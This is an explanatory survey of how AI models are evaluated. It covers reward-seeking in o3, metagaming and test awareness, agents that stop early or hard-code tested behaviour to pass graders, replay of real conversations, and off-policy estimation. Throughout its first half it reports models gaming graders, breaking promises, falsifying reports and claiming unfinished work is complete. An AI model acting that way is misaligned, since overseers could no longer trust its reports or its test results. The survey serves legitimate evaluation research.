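A model trained by reinforcement learning may come to aim at whatever its grader rewards instead of what its developers intended. Both aims lead to the same behaviour when the grader rewards what the developers intended, so an ordinary test cannot distinguish them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the first aim reward-seeking and measures it by changing a model's beliefs about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

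They used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The experiment had three steps:

1. A language model wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, set in a fictional world. In that world the grader prefers one style of code and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite.
2. The researchers trained one copy of o3 on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped.
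3. Both copies did the same coding tasks, and the researchers counted how often each used the style.

The result is the

grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the opposite.

The other party is necessary because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might not believe the statement or might think it was part of a test.

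The styles were neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Testing three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions required 36 separately trained copies of each version of o3. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader rose from the earliest version to the latest against all three other parties. Gaps between pairs that left out the grader changed comparatively little, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described. The rise was clear on short Python problems but mixed on more realistic programming exercises.

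Another experiment made the model choose between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completion and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
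|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it was given any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded completion therefore changed little, and nearly all of the gap comes from the fall to 9%. A tester who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model was honest, when its honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

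To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models with known aims. On the short Python problems, it correctly identified whether a model had been trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On the other three evaluations, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The gap was also larger in two models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to cheat on coding tests than in the original models. It rose from 33 to 86 points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

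The evidence that reward-seeking grew during this training run of o3 is good, but it is limited to that run and mostly to short tasks. The versions also had no safety training, so the 87% is not an estimate for the o3 that OpenAI released.

### Metagaming

The formula for the level gap treats a model as either recognising a test or not. Schoen and Nitishinskaya argue that this is often too simple in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. They apply the word to a model that reasons about grading or oversight outside the scenario in its prompt.

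A model can do this without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in use. In one example, a model's reasoning referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". A model can also be wrong about what the grader rewards. It might correctly infer that a test concerns safety but wrongly conclude that the grader rewards obedience. If it then followed a dangerous instruction, it would score worse because it had recognised the test.

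Metagaming and reward-seeking can also occur separately. A model may reason about its grader and then ignore the grader's preferences, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their experiment.

Alignment tests check whether a model acts as its developers intend. In the o3 run, the share of samples on these tests in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, although broader metagaming increased on both kinds of test. The model did not become significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked afterwards, so training seems to have made it more inclined to mention being tested without improving its ability to detect tests.

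Incentives also affected how often the model reasoned about the evaluation. In one set of questions, the prompt stated that this was an evaluation and that a score above a threshold would block the model's release. Such reasoning became much more common over training in this version, but not in the version where a score below the threshold would block release. A single recognition rate for a model would not show this difference.

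### Stopping when the expected tests pass

A model can also use a guess about the grader to decide when to stop working. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes agents that reasoned about which tests an evaluation would probably run, wrote a couple of easy ones, and declared the task done when those passed. They left parts of the task unfinished but did not tamper with the grader. This is one practitioner's observation from training and evaluating agents, and Fu gives no counts or comparison. Fu links the behaviour to reward-seeking but writes that the cause is unclear.

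Several benchmarks have measured when agents stop working. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models 69 software projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests with a limit of 2 to 4 hours per request. Only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the limit. Agents also stopped early in recorded runs on other benchmarks. The final reports in *Multi-step SWE* help explain why. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and named no shortcoming. In another 26%, it listed failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

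The agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In one web-layout task, the public tests had 2 cases of a certain kind and the hidden tests had 22, and an agent that passed every public test got the hidden ones wrong. Successful runs more often checked the work against something independent, such as an official test suite. *FeatureArc* (2026) found that when a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, it passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, compared with 24.5% after a failed stage.

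These figures are consistent with Fu's report, but they do not establish that the agents were guessing at a grader. An agent that misreads a specification will write tests that repeat the mistake, and will stop when they pass even if it is not considering whether it will be graded. Not all agents stop early. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that one open model ran 18 more commands on average after its own tests first passed, and in one harness it then usually submitted the patch it already had.

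In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) directly varied access to the grader. They asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table as a library, a set of components that other programs can use. The grader's 222 tests operated a demonstration page, since a library does nothing visible by itself. In 6 runs the agents never saw the tests, and in 12 they could run them and see the name and result of each.

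Without the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries, which passed 148 to 189 tests. In 11 of the other 12 runs, they used the tests and passed 221 or 222. But in 7 of the 12, they wrote some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the corresponding part of the library was unused or missing. In one of these runs, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed after the library's resizing code was disabled. In a run whose page used the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail.

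One run passed 221 tests without producing a library, while another passed 189 with its library intact. Someone who wanted the library would prefer the second run despite its lower score. The experiment is small, and the agents could run the grader, so they didn't need to guess. It is still the clearest evidence here that a visible check can change what an agent delivers, because the task, the models and the starting files were the same throughout.

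### Replaying real conversations

One way to remove the signs of a test is to use requests that people have already made. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data and removed identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. A grader then counted how often the model misbehaved. This method produces new behaviour to examine, which statistical reweighting of old logs does not.

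The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts before looking at how often the misbehaviour occurred in use, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They also made forecasts for earlier models after the fact.

Where a rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the same 13. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 7 or 15.

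The assumption that rates would not change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but it was not more accurate on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half and in 3 of the other 9. The result for the first group overstates replay's usefulness, because a forecast of no change must do badly where the change is large, and nobody knows in advance which categories those will be. Replay therefore predicts the direction of a change better than the difficult prompts do, but the GPT-5.4 results give no evidence that it improves the forecast of a typical rate.

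The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service. When they used GPT-5.4 for both sets of replies and changed only the source of the conversations, the largest difference was about 2.5-fold.

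They also measured how easily the replayed conversations could be recognised as tests. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts and classified each as a test or real use, while other monitors checked the original reasoning for signs that the model had recognised a test.

| Source of the runs | Classified as a test | Reasoning stated that this was an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
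| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| SWE-bench | 100.00% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

If q is taken from the first column, the difference from real use is about 0.95 for an ordinary test and close to zero for replayed conversations. But the first column shows what a model can detect when asked, and the other two suggest that it raises the subject much less often unprompted. The classifier also relied largely on obvious features, such as exam-style questions.

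Agents are harder to replay because their commands depend on files and online services that have since changed. For a sample of about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results of commands. A model then tried to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% when the simulator also had the original run, the matching code and other records. The second rate is close to the 50% expected from guessing. This test is stricter than those behind the similar rates in the table.

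Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's private conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error in the predicted misbehaviour rates rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat replays still correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time.

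Replay covers only the next reply, so it misses how users would respond to the new model. By OpenAI's estimate, it also misses behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case of behaviour at that rate on average, and none 37% of the time. Repeated use could also weaken the method. According to the metagaming post, developers turn misbehaviour caught in use into new tests and then improve models against them, and OpenAI has become much more cautious about overfitting to such tests.

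### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave the same way in both cases. In that case, a equals b in the formula and the level gap is zero, however obvious the test is. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only 5 of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between the two settings. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) distinguishes a model's internal representation of a test from a change in its output, because either can occur without the other. In the o3 run, metagaming increased greatly on a survey about seeking power, but the rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change.

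A small average difference can result from larger differences that cancel out. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* divided the statements of an open model, Qwen3-32B, into those about a test of its abilities and those about a test of its safety. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when the statements were about a test of its abilities. If ability tests raised compliance by 20 points and safety tests lowered it by 20, an equal mix would show no average effect. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* also describes effects in both directions. A model may try to pass the test, or it may comply more readily with a harmful request because the consequences seem unreal.

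The strongest evidence that recognising a test changes the behaviour of a widely used model concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. Suppressing those features may have had other effects, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of recognising a test. Fu cites an estimate by Redwood Research that recognition accounted for 25% of the model's apparent improvement on certain artificial scenarios in the average case and 90% in the worst.

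Counting how often models mention tests can miss cases where a test changes their behaviour. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, a harmless kind of annotation, to their code more often in settings that looked like tests. When they resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test, a difference of 7.0% remained in one model and 65.3% in another. Because they trained the models to behave this way, the experiment does not show how common such behaviour is, but it does show that the absence of any mention of a test is weak evidence that a model is ignoring it.

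For common behaviour, a developer can avoid the uncertainty about a − b by replaying real conversations, which keeps q nearly the same in the test and in use. If a dangerous action is too rare to appear in replay, the developer has to construct a scenario, which the model will probably be able to recognise as a test. The result is then only as reliable as the evidence that this model acts the same way whether or not it recognises a test.

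## Estimating performance in use from logs and calibration data

A developer can often estimate a policy's score in use before releasing it by combining test results with records of how people use an existing system. The method that works depends on how the conditions of use differ from the test conditions.

### Averaging the score curve over logged stopping times

If training and use differ only in when runs stop, the developer needs a curve of the average score at each stopping time and a record of when runs end in use. For agents, the curve can come from recorded runs. For reasoning models, the tester can force an answer at regular intervals and average the scores at each stopping point. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) uses intervals of 100 tokens. The tokens in the answer should count towards the token budget, because stopping the reasoning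 early in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* sometimes made answers to hard problems up to ten times as long.

Suppose that users stop runs at one of three times, with these invented shares and scores:

| Stop after | Share of logged runs | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50% | 40 | 25 |
| 10 minutes | 30% | 50 | 55 |
| 60 minutes | 20% | 55 | 75 |

A's estimated score in use is 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 55 = 46, and B's is 44. In a test at 60 minutes, B would have led by 20 points.

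A's 2-point lead disappears if about 6% of runs move from 1 minute to 60, since the total variation condition puts the limit at 2/35. If the shares come from only 100 logged runs, sampling error in the shares alone also gives the lead a standard error of 1.4 points. Reducing this to 0.44 takes about 1,000 runs. A developer who trusts the shares can also use them in training, as the budget weights in Qi and colleagues' objective.

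Stopping times vary widely in real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, its coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. The 45-minute figure had nearly doubled in three months, while the median had hardly changed. Old logs may therefore be good enough for estimating the share of short runs but badly out of date for estimating the share of long ones.

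These durations do not measure how long users are willing to wait, because a turn also ends when the agent finishes or asks a question. Suppose that 20 of 100 users interrupt at 1 minute, the agent finishes 50 of the runs at 5 minutes, and 10 of the remaining 30 users interrupt at 10 minutes. Users interrupted 30% of the runs. But a slower agent would have kept those 50 users waiting, and if they are as patient as the others, a third of them would have left at 10 minutes. The share of users who leave within 10 minutes would then be 20% + 80% × 1/3, or about 47%. Medical statisticians call this correction the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

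A new policy can also change when users stop the agent. In Anthropic's sample of interruptions, 32% of users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, 17% found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% already had enough help to continue alone. These reasons all depend on what the agent has done so far. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so how often users interrupt also depends on their experience. A small trial that gives the new policy to randomly chosen users would measure their stopping times directly.

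### Reweighting logged actions

If the new policy would take different actions from the old one, the old runs have to be reweighted. This is off-policy evaluation. Let μ(a|s) be the probability that the old policy takes action a in situation s, and π(a|s) the probability that the new one does. The weight of logged run i is

w_i = the product over its steps of π(a|s) / μ(a|s).

If G_i is the score of that run, the importance-weighted estimate of the new policy's score is

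(w_1 G_1 + w_2 G_2 + … + w_n G_n) / n.

The estimate gives more weight to runs that the new policy would produce more often. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of n, which adds a small bias but usually makes the estimate more stable.

For example, a help desk's old policy sends 80% of customers to an article and 20% to a person, and a new policy would send half to each. Among 100 logged customers, the article solves the problem for 60% of the 80 sent to it, and the person for 90% of the other 20. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the article and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the person, so the new policy's estimated success rate is (80 × 0.625 × 0.6 + 20 × 2.5 × 0.9) / 100 = 75%.

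Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size (ESS) here is 100² / 156.25 = 64. According to *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), the variance of a weighted average is roughly the variance of one observation divided by the ESS. The 100 logged customers therefore give an estimate about as precise as one from 64 customers who had used the new policy.

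Longer runs are much harder to reweight because the ratios multiply. With ten independent decisions of this kind per run, the ESS falls to about 0.64¹⁰, or 1.2%, of the number of runs. With twenty such decisions, 100,000 logged runs give an ESS of about 13.

The logs contain no results for actions the old policy never takes. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out that collecting more runs from the same policy does not solve this. For language models, the probabilities are also hard to obtain. The formulas in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) replace the true ratio with a stand-in computed from the likelihood of the agent's text.

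### A test in Wordle

Wordle, a game in which players guess a hidden word from coloured clues, allows a clean test of the method. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* used a small language model and a list of 156 words, so every probability could be calculated exactly. The logs held 2,000 games played by one policy, which chose a word at random 15% of the time so that every word had some chance of appearing.

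The score was a deliberately flawed reward that gave too much credit for letters in the wrong position. Some of the new policies had learned to exploit this flaw. The experimenter estimated each policy's score from the logs and then measured it by having the policy play.

| New policy | ESS as a share of the 2,000 games | Estimated score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the logged policy | 0.64 | 0.397 | 0.385–0.401 |
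| Worse player | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.355 |
| Better player | 0.03 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Mild exploiter | 0.00 | 0.321 | 0.443 |
| Exploiter that still solved most games | 0.00 | 0.507 | 0.524 |
| Strong exploiter | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The estimate for the policy closest to the logged one was accurate. All three exploiters had an ESS of 0.00, so the logs contained no usable evidence about them. The exact match in the last row appears to be luck, because weighting the same games a second way gave 0.250. The two weightings agreed closely for the policy in the first row.

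ESS reflects how far a policy has moved from the logged one, whether for better or worse, so a low ESS does not show that a policy is cheating. In the experiment, the better player fell below the threshold of 0.05, while the worse player passed.

Even with perfect estimates, a developer could not have identified the exploiters, because the estimates were of the flawed reward. In one set of games, the exploiter that still solved most games received a reward of 0.527, compared with 0.396 for the logged policy. But its true score, which also counted how quickly it solved each word, was lower, at 0.207 against 0.256. To detect this from logs, a developer would need better coverage and a record of the true score. The experiment used one small model and one random seed, and the exploiters had learned from a scripted teacher, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

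### When the diagnostics look better than the evidence

A high ESS does not guarantee a good estimate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared five ways of setting up a language model on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Smoothing the weights raised the ESS from under 1% of the sample to over 80%, but the resulting estimates still ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

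Smoothing makes the weights more equal but does not add the responses that the logs lack. Landesberg and Narayan therefore also measured coverage, the share of logged responses that would be typical of the new policy. It was 19–49% for policies that clearly differed from the logged one, and they recommend at least 70%. Generating new responses and grading them with a calibrated automatic judge ranked 94% of pairs correctly, but the reference grades came from GPT-5, so this figure measures agreement with another model, not with users. When running the new policy is cheap and safe, as it usually is for a chatbot, generating new responses is better than relying on logs.

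In medicine, trying out a new policy is expensive and risky. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) used hospital records to evaluate a system that chooses doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. They estimated that the system's choices were worth 0.214 more than the doctors' (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300), on a scale where the final outcome counts as −1 or 1.

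The effective sample size (ESS) was 1.9 out of 500 patients, and one patient had two-thirds of the weight. Pei and colleagues had also limited each ratio to between 1/20 and 20, which changed 47% of the ratios. They used a doubly robust estimate, in which a model fitted to the records predicts the outcomes and the weighted records correct its predictions. With so few effective patients, the weighted records can correct little, so the result depends mainly on the fitted model.

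A second estimate agreed with the first, but both used the same fitted model, and the interval leaves out the uncertainty from fitting it. Pei and colleagues say the system needs a prospective evaluation before any clinical use, and the ESS alone is enough reason for one. Even a policy they trained to imitate the doctors had an ESS of only 2.46, so reweighting long courses of treatment is itself part of the problem.

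### Choosing a stopping rule on the user's own questions

Logs are much more informative about stopping early. As in the replays of agent runs, a record of a full run contains the result of every earlier stop, as long as the tester has the model's answer at each point, so the tester doesn't need to reweight the data.

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* uses such records to choose between a fixed token budget and a learned rule. Under the learned rule, the model gives a provisional answer at up to 14 checkpoints, and a small classifier uses the model's confidence, the stability of its answers and similar signs to decide whether to stop.

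In one example, Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens about a problem whose answer is 109. Its provisional answer was 112 after 256 tokens and 119 after 384. From 512 tokens onwards it was 109. A rule that stops at 256 tokens therefore loses a question that full reasoning would have answered correctly. The operator sets a limit α on the share of all questions lost in this way. This also limits the fall in accuracy, because

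accuracy of full reasoning − accuracy with early stopping = share lost − share gained ≤ share lost.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The operator collects questions with known answers from the users' own workload and records the model's full reasoning and provisional answers.
2. One part of the questions trains the classifier, and the rest are for calibration.
3. A statistical method called Learn-then-Test checks which budgets and which settings of the learned rule keep the loss below α.
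4. The operator deploys the cheapest candidate that passes, or keeps full reasoning if none is cheaper.

The third step tests each candidate against the assumption that it loses more than α of all questions. If the candidate loses k of n calibration questions, the test computes the probability of k or fewer losses when the true rate is exactly α. The candidate passes if this probability is at most δ, the permitted chance of error. With α and δ both at 5%, a candidate with no losses needs at least 59 questions to pass, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With 200 questions, a candidate can lose at most four and still pass.

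Testing many candidates would normally increase the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. The procedure avoids this by testing them from most to least cautious and stopping at the first failure. An unsafe candidate can then pass only if the first unsafe one does, which has a probability of at most δ. When the operator compares fixed budgets with learned rules, each family gets half of δ, which raises the minimum to 72 questions.

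Neither family was always better. The table shows the cost saved relative to full reasoning, for Qwen3-32B at α = 5%. Asking for a provisional answer is cheap if the service can reuse the reasoning it has already processed, but some services charge for sending that reasoning again.

| Questions | Charge for sending the reasoning again | Fixed budget | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 33.6% | 50.6% |
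| GSM8K | A quarter of the price of new tokens | 23.6% | 0% |
| MMLU-Pro | None | 33.4% | 19.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | A quarter of the price of new tokens | 25.5% | 0% |

With no charge, the learned rule saved 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more than the fixed budget on free-form mathematics with two Qwen3 models. On MMLU-Pro, the fixed budget saved 4.4 to 14.3 points more on average across four models, though two of those differences were within the variation between random splits of the questions. Full reasoning gets many MMLU-Pro questions wrong. Cutting the reasoning short on those questions loses no correct answers, and a fixed budget does this whenever the reasoning is long.

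This explanation is incomplete, because the learned rule did better on GPQA Diamond, where full reasoning also fails on many questions. Some correct answers there appeared very late, so a safe fixed budget had to be long. In 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, the better family changed at least once as the permitted loss α rose from 5% to 20%.

Using calibration questions to choose between the learned-rule and fixed-budget families saved 23.7% on average when the service did not charge for resending the reasoning. Always using the learned rule saved 22.7%, and always using a fixed budget saved 20.5%. The average gain is small, but when the service did charge, always using one family could fall short by as much as 27.4 points on some workload. Choosing between them fell short by at most 11.6 points, on a task with only 99 calibration questions.

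The guarantee requires later questions to come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. When rules were used on another question set without recalibration, the loss exceeded 5% in 18 of 44 cases for fixed budgets and 18 of 44 for learned rules. Rules calibrated on short problems were usually too aggressive on long ones. With Qwen3-8B, moving from GSM8K to MATH-500 led to losses of 22.6% for the fixed budget and 21.6% for the learned rule. Recalibrating on the new questions brought the average loss below 5% in every case.

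The operator would not notice such losses from the answers users receive, because a model that stops early does not produce the answer it would have reached by reasoning to the end. Checking for them requires running the model with and without early stopping on a sample of recent questions with known answers.

### Training a policy to be easier to evaluate

The methods so far treat the policy as fixed. Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, instead train the policy so that a short test predicts its performance well. They compare this to a driving test, which uses a few situations to judge how someone will drive in general.

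The short test takes place in an assessment environment. In most of their experiments, this was the ordinary environment with five fixed starting points and runs of only 10 or 25 steps. An evaluator, which is a second neural network, receives the scores from these runs and predicts the policy's score from any other starting point. Training maximises

expected score − β × average squared error of the prediction.

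A larger β puts more weight on predictability. Suppose one policy scores 100 with a squared error of 20, and another scores 90 with an error of 5. The second is better under this objective when 90 − 5β > 100 − 20β, which means β > 2/3. Above that value, the objective favors the policy with the more accurate forecast, even though it scores 10 points lower.

Deshmukh and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general when the evaluator stays fixed. Let policies 1 and 2 be the best ones for β₁ and a larger β₂, with scores J₁ and J₂ and errors E₁ and E₂. Each is at least as good as the other under its own objective:

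J₁ − β₁E₁ ≥ J₂ − β₁E₂ and J₂ − β₂E₂ ≥ J₁ − β₂E₁.

Adding these inequalities gives (β₂ − β₁)(E₁ − E₂) ≥ 0, so the error cannot rise with β. The first inequality then gives J₁ − J₂ ≥ β₁(E₁ − E₂) ≥ 0, so the score cannot rise either. In three simple video games, scores fell when β increased and the evaluator stayed fixed.

Training the evaluator alongside the policy removed most of this drawback. For three simulated robots, the table compares this approach with ordinary training followed by the most accurate of three off-policy methods.

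| Robot task | Prediction error, ordinary training | Prediction error, evaluation-aware training | Score relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5.28 | 4.18 | 105.2% |
| Reacher (reaching a target) | 35.30 | 13.90 | 100.0% |
| Ant (walking on four legs) | 15.80 | 16.47 | 99.9% |

The error fell by more than half on Reacher and slightly on HalfCheetah, while the difference on Ant was well within the margin of error. In a separate navigation task, the assessment environment had no obstacles, and the agent moved twice as far per step as in the real task. The prediction error was 1.65, compared with 2.11 for the best off-policy method after ordinary training, and the policies' scores did not clearly differ.

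The short tests added less than 1% to the number of training steps. But the evaluator learned from the policy's full runs in what Deshmukh and colleagues call the deployment environment, to which training had unlimited access. In a hospital or on a public road, a developer would have to use a simulator instead, and the experiments do not show whether the forecasts would remain accurate if the simulator were wrong.

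### Conditions to report with a score

Readers can apply these methods to a published score only if they know the conditions under which it was obtained. Guidance on this is still being developed. According to a public response, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2*, NIST's draft benchmark guidance covers agents' harnesses, their token, time and cost budgets, and their stopping conditions. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, excludes agent evaluations because they raise further questions about reliability, harness design and the sealed environments in which agents run.

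A report of results should state at least:

- the stopping rule, including whether the policy knew its limit and how the tester scored unfinished runs;
- the budget in tokens, time and money, with the share of runs that reached it;
- the number of attempts per problem, and who or what chose among the answers;
- the harness and its version, with the tools it provides and whether it restarts an agent that quits;
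- the source of the inputs, including who wrote them, when, and how the tester selected them.

If the score is estimated from logs, the report should also state which policy produced the logs, the effective sample size and the coverage. For a calibrated stopping rule, it should give the number of calibration questions and the permitted loss.

A company can report all this in a few lines. It might say that its agent resolved 62% of 300 support requests, drawn at random from October's traffic, with one attempt each in a named harness. It might also say that the agent was told its 30-minute limit, that 8% of runs reached it, and that those runs counted as failures. If the company also gives scores from separate runs with limits of 5 minutes and 2 hours, a buyer whose staff wait for different lengths of time can average the scores, weighting each by how often its staff would wait that long.
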